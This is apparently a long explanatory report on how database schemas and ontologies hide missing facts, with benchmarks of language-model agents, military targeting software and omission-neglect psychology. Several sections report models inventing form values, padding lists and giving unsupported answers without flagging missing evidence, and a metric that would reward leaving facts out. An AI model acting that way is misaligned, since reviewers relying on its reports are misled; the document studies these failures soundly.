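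Because of this, a null, which was already ambiguous, can also mean that the value exists but the reader isn't allowed to see it. Palantir's *Mandatory control properties* describes the same result when an object draws on several sources and the user is allowed to see only some of them. Suppose the city had linked building 17 to its school but restricted data about children to the education office. The demolition reviewer might then see a blank where the school's name belonged, or no School object at all, and take either to mean that there was no school. The reviewer can't see the link even though the schema has a place for it and the record is correct.

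According to Palantir's *The Ontology system*, an agent must take its permissions from a human user or from a project. The purpose of this rule is to prevent leaks, and an agent with the reviewer's permissions can't show the reviewer anything they aren't allowed to see. But the agent can't see that data either, so neither can catch a problem the other missed because the data was hidden. Designers of an oversight process may prefer a second reviewer with different permissions. At the least, a screen could distinguish "withheld" from "empty", although in some settings even the word "withheld" would reveal too much.

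Palantir's *Ontology permissions* separates the right to see an object type from the right to see its objects. Someone could therefore learn that the system has an object type for schools without seeing any school's records.

### Agents that can query the schema

Some designs let the agent look up what the schema contains before it plans a search. *Deterministic Legal Agents* (de Martim, 2025) specifies tools for answering questions about Brazilian law from a knowledge graph of laws, their parts, the versions of each part and the acts that changed them. Separate tools list the graph's top-level types of item, its themes and the kinds of legal change it records. The agent can then build its query from terms that exist in the graph, whereas an agent working from an outdated manual might make one up.

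The search tools also show uncertainty that a simpler tool would hide. A search for "Article 6 of the Constitution" returns a ranked list of candidates with confidence scores. Once the agent has chosen one, the remaining steps are exact. To find the wording in force on 20 May 2001, the agent requests the version valid on that date and then its text. A log records every call for a reviewer to inspect.

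With tools like these, the city's agent could find that "use" accepts three values and holds only one at a time. It could then write "the register cannot show a second use", which would be far more informative to the reviewer than "no occupants recorded". But a list of permitted values doesn't show what it omits, so the agent would have to work out for itself that second uses matter. De Martim also warns that if the graph lacks an event or a cross-reference, the tools may run correctly and still return misleading evidence. The paper is a specification and reports no test of how agents perform with these tools.

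Payne and colleagues propose a more direct check. Before querying a knowledge graph, the agent or an intermediary lists the terms the task depends on and tests whether the graph's schema can express each one. In the demolition task, "building" and "storage" pass, but "occupants" fails because the register has no field for people. The agent would learn before its first query that the register can't support claims about occupants. This works only if somebody includes "occupants" in the task. If the instruction is only "list disused storage buildings", every term passes.

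### The case for the layer

All of these limits would remain without an ontology layer. An agent working directly on the buildings register would find the same single value for building 17 and would probably never see the education office's list, whereas the layer can bring the two sources together.

Shared definitions prevent a common error. Chethan describes one temperature sensor that is known as TT-4201 to engineers, %IW64 in the machine's controller and ReflowZone4 in the factory's management software. An agent without a common definition treats these as three sensors and reasons about each separately. Several agents without one can also end up using different names for the same machine. Writing the definitions took Chethan four to eight hours per industry, plus one to three days of research. The six simulated factories were small, though, with six stations in five of them and fourteen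 in the other.

The layer also restricts agents in ways that an overseer should want. According to Palantir, an agent can use a tool only if it has access to the underlying data, and every action needs explicit permission. De Martim argues that an agent that writes its own database queries may leave out a date filter and return a repealed law in a well-formed answer. A fixed set of read-only tools prevents the agent from writing its own queries and gives fewer opportunities to an attacker who hides instructions in a document.

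For auditors and courts, decision lineage may be the most valuable part. Palantir's software records when someone made a decision, on which version of the data, and through which application. An auditor investigating the demolition of building 17 could see that the register contained "storage" on the day of the approval. That would clear a reviewer accused of ignoring a warning and direct attention to the register. Without this record, the auditor would have only today's data and people's memories.

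### Measured gains in accuracy

In an early test, Sequeda, Allemang and Jacob (2023) asked GPT-4 business questions about a database with a standard insurance schema. It answered 16% correctly when it queried the database directly, and 54% when it queried a knowledge graph of the same data.

Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Ontology-Constrained Neural Reasoning in Enterprise Agentic Systems*, ran a larger experiment with a control that the earlier one lacked. They gave 50 business tasks to three language models under four conditions, three times each, for 1,800 runs in all. In one condition the agent had no added information. In another it had an ontology of roles, concepts and procedures written into its instructions, and in another it had eight paragraphs of plain text drawn from the same source as the ontology. The remaining condition added a quality check to the ontology, which made no significant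 difference. These are the mean scores, out of 1, for the main model, Claude Sonnet 4:

| Industry | Nothing added | Plain text | Ontology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial technology | 0.66 | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| Insurance | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Healthcare | 0.63 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| Vietnamese banking | 0.47 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Vietnamese insurance | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Mean | 0.58 | 0.83 | 0.77 |

The ontology raised the mean score from 0.58 to 0.77, with the largest gains in the two Vietnamese industries, where the model's prior knowledge was presumably weakest. But plain text did at least as well overall, and for this model none of the differences between text and ontology was statistically significant. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from giving the agent the right information in any form. Tuan and Sanyal reply that their text was unusually tidy, that real documents would do worse,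 and that software can check an ontology in ways it can't check prose. The ontology lowered scores on some familiar topics. On a question about the combined ratio, a standard measure of an insurer's profitability, the score fell from 0.81 to 0.50, perhaps because the added material crowded out the model's existing knowledge.

The scores warrant some caution because Claude Sonnet 4 was both the main model tested and the judge of all the answers, no human experts checked its marks, and the first author built the platform that supplied the ontologies. Tuan and Sanyal also cite larger gains from other teams. Sharma and colleagues (2025) reported 55% better recall of facts across four models, and Ali and colleagues (2026) reported 98% accuracy on clinical questions for a system with a knowledge graph, compared with 37% for ChatGPT-4.

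A more basic problem is that the schema could supply every answer in each experiment. Tuan and Sanyal took their correct answers from the ontology itself. Chethan wrote one routine question for each tool in each industry, answerable with that tool's data. Sequeda and colleagues scored answers against reference queries on the database. The results therefore show how well an agent finds what a schema contains, but not how it handles a question that the schema can't answer.

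One of Tuan and Sanyal's measures would even penalise an agent for mentioning something outside the ontology. They define terminological fidelity as

TF = (terms in the answer that match the ontology) / (all domain terms in the answer).

Suppose an agent's answer about building 17 uses the terms "storage", "owner" and "weekend school", and the ontology defines only the first two. The answer scores 2/3, but it would score 1 if the agent left out "weekend school". The judge in the experiment worked from a rubric and may not have applied the formula so strictly, but a company that selected its agents by this measure would favour those that don't mention the school.

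A test would matter more to a reviewer if it included questions whose answers the register can't hold, such as "Is anyone taught at 4 Canal Street?", and gave full marks for replying "the register can't show this".

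## Can language models make up for what a schema leaves out?

A language model can recover a fact that the schema omits if somebody wrote it down elsewhere and the model can read it. When models have only the schema, they usually answer anyway without mentioning that anything is missing.

### Questions the database can't answer

A text-to-SQL system uses a model to translate an ordinary question into an SQL query, which software then runs on the database. As early as 2020, researchers used a benchmark called TriageSQL to test whether such systems could recognise unanswerable questions, but the models of that time are long out of date. More recently, *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on questions that have no good answer and found that training models to reason step by step reduced abstention (declining to answer) by 24% on average.

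Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PremiseSQL*, tested 16 newer models on databases. They took 1,800 answerable questions from standard collections and introduced one flaw into each, by changing either the question or the schema that the model saw. In 200 cases the schema lacked a table, column or relation that the answer needed. Other questions contradicted themselves, were too vague, or called for knowledge from outside the database. Each model also received the 1,800 original questions, and it saw every question under three different instructions. These are the averages:

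| Instruction to the model | Flaws noticed | Sound questions that got a query | Sound questions judged valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a query | 32% | 99% | – |
| The question may contain errors | 67% | 90% | 83% |
| The question contains an error | 93% | 52% | 32% |

With no warning, even the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, detected only 49% of the flaws. Newer models did not always do better than their predecessors. OpenAI's detection rate rose from 26% with GPT-5.4 to 42% with GPT-6.1 Sol, but DeepSeek's fell from 42% with V3.2 to 25% with V4.1 Flash. The strongest warning produced high scores mainly because it led models to report flaws whether or not there were any. Qwen3.5-397B, for example, detected 97% of the flaws but wrote queries for fewer than 1% of the sound questions.

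Under the two warnings, models that judged a flawed question valid wrote a query for it 99.9% of the time. In 73% of the 8,000 failures that Lin and colleagues classified, the model added an assumption of its own. In their example, someone asks about "person with id 5", the schema doesn't determine which kind of person that is, and the model picks the table of actors. The query returns a result, and the user has no sign that the model guessed.

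Missing tables and columns were harder to detect than most other flaws. With the milder warning, models detected 59% of them, compared with 97% of the questions that contradicted themselves. To detect a missing column, a model has to work out what data the answer needs and then check whether the schema includes it, whereas a contradiction is visible in the question itself.

Warnings also cause false alarms, which matter more when gaps are rare. Suppose 10 of every 100 questions to the city's agent need a field that the register lacks. At the average rates for the milder warning, the agent would flag about 6 of those 10, but also about 16 of the 90 sound questions, so nearly three in four of its flags would be wrong. Results depend heavily on the model. Under the same warning, Gemini 3.1 Pro detected 71% of all flaws and classified 99% of the sound questions as valid, so most of its flags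 would be right.

Models do no better when they can open the files and write their own code. In *TrustDABench*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) took questions that a set of spreadsheets could answer, then damaged the files so that the questions could no longer be answered. This produced 1,205 unanswerable cases, most commonly by removing a necessary field (396 cases). GPT-5.5, the best of the eight models, refused outright and gave the right reason in 13% and 20% of cases on the two collections of tasks, and gave no valid refusal in 67% and 70%. In the rest, it identified the problem but still gave an answer. The other seven models gave no valid refusal in 80% to 96% of cases. Shi and colleagues examined the cases without a refusal in one collection and found that in 75% of them the model gave an unsupported answer without indicating any problem.

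Those rates combine seven kinds of damage, and models handled a missing field better than most of the other kinds. But both experiments were easier than the demolition case in one respect, because each question asked for the thing that was missing. A model could in principle compare the question with the schema and detect the mismatch. The request to the city's agent is only for a list of disused storage buildings and doesn't mention schools.

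### Forms that require an answer

An agent often has to write its findings into a form with fixed fields, and the form itself can cause invention. Usman (2026), in *PhantomFill*, showed 13 models a social media post with 12,400 likes and 870 replies, withheld the text of the replies, and asked how people were reacting. The honest answer was that nobody could tell. Each model answered in prose, then in a form that allowed "insufficient evidence" or a blank in every field, then in a form that required a mood from a fixed list, several themes and a typical quotation. The table gives the share of trials in which the model invented a reaction, with 40 trials in most cells:

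| Model | Prose | Form with a way out | Form without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Nine open-weight models | 65–100% | 60–100% | 100% |

GPT-5.5 clearly detected that the evidence was missing, because it reported this in prose and in the form that had an option for doing so. It invented a reaction only when the form had no such option. Haiku has a zero in the last column because it refused to fill in the form in all 40 trials, and Opus refused in 39 of 53. These refusals were honest, but software that expects a completed form would treat them as a malfunction, and an engineer might well respond by switching to a more compliant model.

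The open-weight models, which anyone can download, mostly didn't use the escape option. Telling models not to infer a mood didn't reliably help either. With the strict form, that instruction made no difference for four of the six models Usman tried it on.

In a second task, GPT-5.5 received support tickets for telephone calls that nobody had transcribed. It invented the customer's mood in 20 of 20 trials, because that field accepted only values from a list with no "unknown" option. It never invented a quotation, because the quotation field accepted any text and the model could write that no quotation was available. The city's "use" field has no "unknown" option either, so an agent that has to complete it for an unsurveyed building is in the same position as GPT-5.5 was with the mood field. The trials were few and the inputs artificial, so the exact percentages matter less than the difference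 between formats.

Some designers tell models to guess when they can't fill a required field. *SO-Bench* (2025), a test of how well models turn images into structured records, includes a prompt instructing the model to enter the schema's default value or, if there is none, the first permitted value on the list. If the city used this rule, a smudged entry for a building's use would become "dwelling", a safe mistake. If somebody reordered the list so that "storage" came first, the same smudge would put the building near the top of the demolition list. In both cases, the entry would look the same as one from a surveyor.

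Requiring a minimum number of entries has a similar effect on real documents. In *Padding to k*, Barali and Paudel (2026) gave eight open-weight models 558 documents and asked for lists, such as all the requests in an email. When the schema set a minimum that the document couldn't meet, the share of lists with too many entries rose from 34.5% to 55.4%. For an email with a single request, a model returned that request along with a sentence that asked for nothing and the sign-off "Thanks, Alan".

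Most of the padding was text from the document, and about half of the added entries would pass an automatic check that each entry occurs in the source. A reviewer who spot-checks an agent's list against the document would also find the words there. Automatic retries made padding more common. When software rejected a short list and sent the error message back to the model, one model's padding rate rose from 10% to 69%. However, minimums of two or more are rare in practice. Barali and Paudel found them in 0.3% of 9,542 real schemas, and a minimum of at least one in 7.7%.

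### Gaps in knowledge graphs

Experiments on incomplete knowledge graphs mostly delete individual facts and leave the schema unchanged. In the city example, the graph would still have a relation called "meets in", but nobody would have recorded that the weekend school meets in building 17. Missing data like this should be an easier problem than a schema gap, because the model can still detect that such a relation exists.

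Models still rarely abstain. In *KG-Guard*, Sawczyn, Bielak and Kajdanowicz (2026) gave a model questions, each with a relevant piece of a graph. The model could only name items in that piece or reply "unknown", and the piece did not always contain the answer. On three test sets with 6,240 questions in all, "unknown" made up 6%, 23% and 12% of the model's outputs, and wrong items made up 46%, 55% and 63%. These figures overstate the effect of the gaps, because some of the wrong answers came from poor reasoning about facts that were present.

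Where facts are missing matters more than how many are missing. *MissDiag* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) removed up to 30% of the facts behind each of 1,050 questions and compared the effects on the answers. Removing facts next to the answer did the most harm, while removing background about the subject of the question often made no difference and sometimes helped. A graph's overall completeness is therefore a poor guide to whether it can answer a particular question.

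A model can also try to restore missing facts from what it learned in training. Kang, Fu and Zhao (2026), in *When Correct Edges Cannot Be Verified*, tested this with a small model on graphs from which they had deleted known facts, so they could check its guesses. Only 3% to 14% of the links it generated matched a deleted fact. When they accepted only links supported by a collection of texts, 15% to 21% matched, but 24% to 50% of the links they rejected were correct. Between 76% and 96% of the correct links had no supporting passage in the collection.

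Reviewers will reject many true links if they require a source for every link that an agent adds, but they will accept mostly false ones if they don't. Only 3% to 5% of the correct answers depended on an unsupported link.

*Explore-over-Graph* (2026) describes a better method, which combines a language model with statistical patterns in the graph to recover missing connections. It improved answers with six models, and its advantage grew as the graphs became sparser. But these patterns come from facts of the same kind that the graph already holds. If the city's graph has no relation between schools and buildings, it contains no examples from which to infer one.

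### The case for letting models read more

So far the models have worked mainly from the schema and its data. If the city also gives the agent a scan of the surveyor's form, a language model can read the margin note about weekend classes as easily as the rest of the form. Nobody has to think of adding a field for part-time schools beforehand, as they would for an older program that could only filter rows. Including the scan therefore loosens the schema's limits with little extra work.

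Models also seem better at admitting ignorance when they search text. *Rethinking Agentic RAG* (2026) reports a test in which the researchers removed the passages that supported the answers to 400 questions in each of three collections. Agents with an ordinary search tool refused to answer 77% of the time and answered wrongly 13% of the time. With a tool that let them require exact words, they refused 83% of the time and were wrong 8%. The paper's explanation is that repeated failures to find a specific word are a clear sign of missing evidence, whereas a similarity search may still return something that looks relevant. The comparison with the spreadsheet tests is loose because the models and questions differ, but the gap is large.

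Language models can propose new categories as well as read old notes. Most extraction systems start with a schema and look for facts that fit it. *AutoSchemaKG* (Bai et al., 2025) presents a system that extracts facts without a schema and then groups them into categories that the model names itself. The paper applies the system to about 50 million documents and reports more than 90% agreement between the model's categories and ones that people had written. This is good evidence that a model can rebuild a conventional schema without help, but weaker evidence that it can find gaps, because a category that people forgot would be missing from the reference list, and finding it would not raise the agreement score.

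Looser extraction can bring in more errors, though few of them are invented. Barali and Paudel describe an audit by Qian (2026) of models extracting names from reports on computer security threats. About 66% of the false entries were real text from the wrong context, and only about 1% had no support in the report. A strict limit of three items raised the share of correct entries in one category from 6% to 38%. This is a strong argument for a tight schema when a database feeds automatic decisions. But the limit also discards any true items beyond the third, and an overseer looking for what everyone else missed may prefer a longer list with more errors.

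A model that sees several sources could also report where they disagree, as when the register lists building 17 as "storage" and the education office lists a school at the same address. Models did this very badly without being prompted to. Shi and colleagues planted irreconcilable values for the same fact in some files and gave two different columns the same heading in others. On a scale where 100 means a full, correctly explained refusal every time, the models averaged 0.5 on these conflicts, compared with 16.5 when information was missing. Prompts that described the possible faults improved the scores, but the scores remained low. A city that wants its agent to report conflicts between sources should therefore explicitly ask it to, and test whether it does.

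### Finding civilians whom targeting records miss

Palantir makes this kind of claim about military targeting, where leaving out a school can lead to many deaths. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes a June 2025 demonstration of the company's Targeting Workbench, which the US Air Force uses. Before a strike, the software can require staff to search for civilian sites within a distance of the target that commanders choose. The search always covers the No Strike List, the military's standard list of protected places such as schools and hospitals. Commanders also choose the other data sets and the number of checks.

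The No Strike List can be out of date, and it doesn't track people who move, so Palantir's engineers proposed adding telephone location data, recent photographs, social media posts, and reports from news organisations and aid groups. One of the engineers, Arnav Jagasia, said that much information about civilians "doesn't come from structured data sources". Much of the added material is free text, images or video, and there is too much of it for staff to go through in the time available. Optional AI tools scan it for signs of civilians, a user confirms or rejects each detection, and later checks can include the result.

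That reasoning is sound but limited, and it matches the case of the margin note. Lauren Spink of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, which campaigns to reduce civilian casualties, also told Air & Space Forces Magazine that AI could help, but she saw a tension between the speed it offers and the need to study the people around a target thoroughly. The demonstration showed that the software can produce detections, but not how many civilians it finds that staff would have missed, how many it misses itself, or how often users wrongly reject a correct detection.

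By late 2026 civilian protection had become part of how Palantir presented itself in Washington. TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) links this focus to the challenge the company expects in a divided capital. On the same day, Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, argued that there is no evidence that Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for AI-assisted targeting, had reduced harm or made strikes more accurate. The analysis appeared in The Intercept and uses records from Airwars, a group that documents civilian casualties. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises its figures for Somalia, where Maven's image recognition arrived in December 2017:

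| Alleged US strikes in Somalia | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, which accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 came from more deaths per strike, which a policy change could also explain. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Strikes there had previously required near certainty that no civilians would be harmed. Looser rules would likely lead to more strikes and more deaths per strike, even without AI.

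The figures therefore can't show that Maven caused deaths, though the headline may suggest it, and Shabibi acknowledges that other factors contributed. They are evidence against any claim that early military AI visibly reduced harm. They don't test Targeting Workbench's civilian detection, because Maven's early software searched images for people and vehicles and did not process reports about schools.

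During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, according to Shabibi, Maven detected a vehicle that military staff had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The attack killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat, who said that they were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim. If his account is right, the software correctly found a vehicle, but neither the "vehicle" label nor the image behind it would show who was inside. Better detection of this kind gives a commander more potential targets unless another source shows who the occupants are.

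Better statistics may be impossible to compile from existing records. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) quotes a US military spokesperson as having "no way of knowing" whether particular strikes used AI. If that is accurate, the strike records either have no field for AI use or have one that nobody fills in reliably. An overseer who wants to know whether AI makes strikes safer then faces the same obstacle as the reviewer of building 17.

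Fewer people may also be available to notice what the tools miss. Turse (2026), in *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*, reports that the Pentagon cut key civilian protection staff, scrapped a records database and developed an AI assistant to speed up the work. An AI tool that reads more sources adds to oversight if experienced staff question its output, but if it replaces those staff, oversight could improve or worsen overall.

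### How the schema comes back

A model that reads free text still depends on somebody's choice of documents. In Palantir's civilian check, the user picks the data sets and the search distance. A town whose residents post photographs and carry smartphones will produce many signs of civilian life, and a poor village with few telephones may produce almost none. Both could be full of people, but a search of the same sources would make the village look emptier. In the city's case, someone has to scan the surveyor's form and include it in the agent's collection. (An analyst's note that went unseen figures in the Minab school strike, which a later section examines.)

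The next restriction is the summary template. To save people from reading every document in full, designers ask the model for a short summary under fixed headings. If the headings are "main use", "condition" and "owner", a model can read the note about weekend classes, follow the designers' instructions perfectly and still leave the classes out. An open heading such as "anything else that might affect the decision" would let the model include them. This heading would need to be optional, because requiring an entry will encourage the padding that Barali and Paudel measured.

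Finally, the finding has to go into a field if other software is to use it. *HUGO-CS* (2026), which describes a dataset on a method of coating surfaces with metal powder, shows how a pipeline can undo a model's additions to a schema. The model sometimes returned fields that were not in the schema, and the researchers' software compared their names with those of any missing fields to find ones the model had misnamed. This is sensible for a scientific dataset. In the city, though, if a model returned "weekend use: teaching" and omitted "use", the software might rename the new field "use", and the word "weekend" would be lost.

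If the agent instead has to fill in "use" itself, it must choose between "storage" and "teaching", as the surveyor did. Choosing "teaching" would probably save the building, but the record would no longer mention the pallets, and the next surveyor to visit on a Wednesday would have good reason to change the entry back. The city could avoid this by adding a text field next to "use" for the agent's note, with a link to the scanned form. But the note would protect the school only if the next agent's tools return that field and the reviewer's screen displays it.

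## Do people notice what a representation leaves out?

People usually don't notice omissions unless they know the subject well or something prompts them to look for them. Psychologists have tested this since the 1970s, mostly by giving people an incomplete list and measuring how much they allow for the missing entries.

### Why a car won't start

In the best-known experiment, from Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein's *Fault Trees* (1978), college students received a fault tree, a diagram that sorts the ways something can go wrong into branches. This one listed reasons a car might not start. Some students saw six named branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh for "all other problems". Others saw only three of the named branches, plus "all other problems". Each student estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch. All the students received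 a warning that the named branches probably didn't cover every possibility.

A student who fully allowed for the missing branches would move their share into "all other problems". Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, report these average percentages:

| Branch | Full tree (93 students) | Pruned tree A (29 students) | Pruned tree B (26 students) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4 | 43.2 | – |
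| Starting system | 19.5 | – | 35.7 |
| Fuel system | 19.3 | 30.9 | – |
| Ignition system | 14.4 | – | 34.3 |
| Other engine problems | 7.6 | 11.6 | – |
| Mischief | 5.1 | – | 7.3 |
| All other problems | 7.8 | 14.0 | 22.7 |
| "All other problems" with full allowance | 7.8 | 46.8 | 61.1 |

The last row is the sum of the full-tree group's estimates for the deleted branches and for "all other problems". With tree A, the "all other problems" category should have grown sixfold, but it less than doubled. The deleted branches accounted for 39 points in the full tree, and the students moved only about 6 of these to "all other problems" and the rest to the branches they could see. The battery's share rose from 26% to 43%, although the students had no new information about batteries.

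Professional mechanics with about 15 years' experience did better than the students, but still allowed for less than half of what was missing. The 13 who saw the full tree gave 6.0% to "all other problems". The 16 who saw tree A gave it 21.5%, but needed to give it 44.1% to account fully for the missing branches. They moved 41% of the missing share to "all other problems" and left the rest with the branches they could see, while students moved only 16% on the same tree. Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive as lay people, which seems a little harsh given that difference, although the groups of mechanics were too small for an exact comparison.

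In a second study, people who saw a pruned tree also gave lower estimates of the overall chance of a starting failure, from any cause, than people who saw the full tree. Similarly, if a demolition form lists asbestos, gas and unstable walls but not occupants, an official using it to assess risk may underestimate both how likely the demolition is to go wrong and how often occupants would be the reason.

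### Why the missing branches don't count

The students might have trusted the diagram, assuming that whoever drew it had included the important causes. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested this explanation against two others. One was availability, meaning that people judge a cause to be common if examples come to mind easily, and a diagram brings only its own branches to mind. The other was ambiguity, meaning that people assign a cause from a missing branch to one of the remaining branches, as when someone might count a faulty starter motor as a battery problem.

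Russo and Kolzow varied the credibility of the diagram's cover story, and separately observed which causes people thought of and which categories they put them in. Availability, or how easily a cause comes to mind, was a broad threat to such estimates. Unavoidable ambiguity about where a cause belonged added to the problem, and credibility explained none of it. Warning reviewers not to trust a form may therefore do little good if the missing item still doesn't come to mind.

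*Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (2005) gives a different explanation. People seem to start by giving every listed category an equal probability, then adjust too little for what they know. In five studies, estimates were biased towards equal probabilities for whatever categories the form listed. A designer can therefore shift people's estimates by splitting one category or merging two. The bias was weaker among people who knew the subject, but leading experts in decision analysis still showed it.

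Equal shares can't fully explain the car experiment. Each pruned tree had four categories, so an equal share was 25%. Someone who started there and adjusted part of the way towards the proper figure for tree A, 46.8%, would finish between the two. But the students gave 14.0%, the mechanics 21.5% and the other students 22.7%, all below 25%. Something else must have lowered those estimates, and the obvious candidate is that unlisted causes didn't come to mind. However, the 2005 paper argues that availability and ambiguity can't fully account for its results, so several causes are probably at work.

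Knowledge of the subject reduces the effect in most of this research. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* compares experts with lay people on pruned fault trees and reports that the more knowledgeable participants were more accurate and less biased, but still didn't fully adjust for the missing branches. The city would benefit from having someone who knows buildings review its demolitions, but that person would still allow too little for a use that the register can't record.

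### Judging a car by its advertisement

Consumer researchers have found a similar pattern, which they call omission neglect, in how people rate products. In *Overestimating the Importance of the Given Information in Multiattribute Consumer Judgment* (Sanbonmatsu, Kardes and colleagues, 2003), 98 business students saw a car dealer's promotion that praised three features of a car. The students then divided 100 points among features according to how much each should count in judging a car. Some had a list of nine features, including the three in the promotion, while others had only those three. Both lists ended with "all other attributes".

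The three promoted features received 35 points on the long list and 81 on the short one. The students then rated the car on a scale from −4 to +4, and the average was 1.65 with the short list and 0.31 with the long one. Everyone had read the same kind of promotion, so the difference came from having to think about the other six features. The students with the long list were not reliably less confident in their ratings.

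Part of the effect may come from a convention of conversation. People normally mention what matters, so a reader may reasonably assume that the features in a description are the important ones. Sanbonmatsu and colleagues accept that this may contribute, but doubt that it is the whole explanation, because people who knew a lot about the product didn't show the effect. Their evidence is not decisive, since experts could make the same assumption and then correct it from their own knowledge. The assumption is wrong for a row in a register anyway, because nobody chose the fields in building 17's row for their relevance to its demolition.

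### Presence and absence

People and animals learn more easily from the presence of something than from its absence, which psychologists call the feature-positive effect. Pigeons learn quickly to peck at a lit key when a black dot marks the trials that bring food. They learn much more slowly when the dot marks the trials without food, even though it is equally informative in both cases.

McCann, Dykeman and colleagues (1986), in *Identity Relation Can Serve as the Distinguishing Feature*, found the effect in adults learning a rule about cards with letters on them. The clue was a pair of matching letters on one side of the card. Those for whom the pair marked the correct choice needed significantly fewer trials than those for whom it marked the wrong one. Tufts University's *Concepts* describes a classroom version with pairs of numbers and immediate feedback. Most students learn the rule within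 ten trials when the correct number has the feature, but almost none learn it within twenty when the correct number lacks it.

The same asymmetry affects what people write down. In *Meaning of Missing Values in Eyewitness Recall and Accident Records*, Uttl and Kisinger (2010) had people watch videos of car accidents and recall as much as they could. Viewers were far more likely to report that an obvious feature was present than that one was absent, even when they knew it was absent. A blank in an accident record may therefore mean that the witness saw that the feature was absent or never looked for it.

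A surveyor who finds no pupils at 4 Canal Street on a Wednesday is similarly unlikely to write "no pupils seen". An official who takes the resulting blank to mean "nothing there" will usually be right, which makes the habit hard to break. Software that follows the closed-world assumption treats the blank the same way.

### When people do notice

Comparison helps people notice what a description leaves out. In another of Sanbonmatsu and colleagues' experiments, 83 students read about a car with three good features besides its price. Some of them also read about a second car, which had six other good features. Students who read only about the first car gave it an average rating of 1.29, but those who read about both gave it 0.66, because the second description drew attention to what the first one lacked. For the city, this suggests showing the reviewer a fully documented building next to the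 one under review.

In one experiment on bicycles, expertise helped people think of features that a description had left out. The 171 students each read one of two sets of four comments about a bicycle, then listed the features that matter most in any bicycle. The two sets covered different features. Students who knew little about bicycles named an average of 2.3 of the features they had read about and 1.0 of those in the other set. Among the most knowledgeable students, the averages were 2.2 and 1.8, too close to count as a difference, but that group had only 18 students.

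People also do better when a cue points to the missing item. *The influence of positive affect on sensitivity to important omissions* (2022) describes a common method, in which people must rate every attribute of a product, including the omitted ones, before they say whether they would buy it. Thinking concretely can also help. In *Effects of Construal Level on Omission Detection and Multiattribute Evaluation*, Pfeiffer, Deval and colleagues (2014) found that people were more sensitive to missing information when they thought in concrete terms than in abstract ones, whether the missing feature was of primary or secondary importance. A reviewer who pictures a crew arriving at 4 Canal Street on a Saturday morning may be more likely to ask who else will be there than one who is approving item 17 on a list.

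Most of these remedies depend on somebody who already suspects what is missing, as does the proof that a schema hides something. The experimenters could put the six missing features on the long list because they had removed them from the short one, but the city's designers have no such list to work from. Expertise and concrete thinking are more promising for gaps nobody has foreseen, because they don't require anyone to name the missing item in advance.

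Noticing an omission may not be enough either. *Missing Product Information Doesn't Bother Consumers as Much as It Should* describes experiments in which people were much too forgiving when sellers deliberately withheld information. Some may notice the omission without concluding that the seller is hiding something. The comparison is imperfect because fields aren't left out of a register to hide something, but a reviewer could similarly see that there is no field for occupants and still approve the demolition.

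### Heuer's grid

Richards Heuer, who spent decades at the CIA, applied this kind of research to intelligence work in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). Heuer argues that analysts understand events through mental models, which are expectations built up from experience and training. Everyone needs these models because there is too much information to take in without them, but they form quickly and resist change. Heuer cites an experiment in which people watched a blurred picture come slowly into focus. Those who started with a blurrier version needed a clearer picture before they recognised it, apparently because they had formed a wrong guess and kept fitting what they saw to it.

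Heuer also retells the mechanics' experiment to warn about absent evidence. He advises analysts to list the relevant things they lack information about, consider what the facts might be in each case, and reduce their confidence accordingly. He says they should also ask whether the lack of information is normal or is itself a sign of something unusual.

Collecting more of the same information does not make up for what a representation leaves out. Heuer describes a study in which eight experienced horse-race handicappers predicted races from 5, 10, 20 and then 40 items of information. Their accuracy stayed about the same, but their confidence rose steadily. Officials in a city that added 35 columns to its buildings register might also become more confident without becoming more accurate, unless one of the columns recorded who uses the building.

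Heuer's best-known proposal is analysis of competing hypotheses. An analyst draws a grid with the possible explanations along the top and the evidence down the side, and marks in each cell whether the evidence is consistent with the explanation. Evidence that fits every explanation doesn't help anyone choose between them, though it may look impressive. The analyst then tries to disprove the explanations, and tentatively prefers the one with the least evidence against it. This is meant to counter confirmation bias, the habit of looking for support for a favourite theory.

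Such a grid is itself a small schema. It permits only the answers along the top, and has room only for evidence that somebody thought worth listing. Suppose an analyst at the city wants to know the use of building 17, and takes the three possible explanations from the three values that the register permits:

| Evidence | Storage | Dwelling | Teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| New pallets arrive every week | consistent | inconsistent | inconsistent |
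| Nobody is registered as living there | consistent | inconsistent | consistent |
| No school inspection is on file | consistent | consistent | inconsistent |
| The upper floor uses electricity only at weekends | inconsistent | inconsistent | inconsistent |
| Items of evidence against | 1 | 3 | 3 |

"Storage" comes out well ahead. The table has no column for the true explanation, storage with a weekend school upstairs, which fits all four items, assuming that inspectors don't visit weekend schools.

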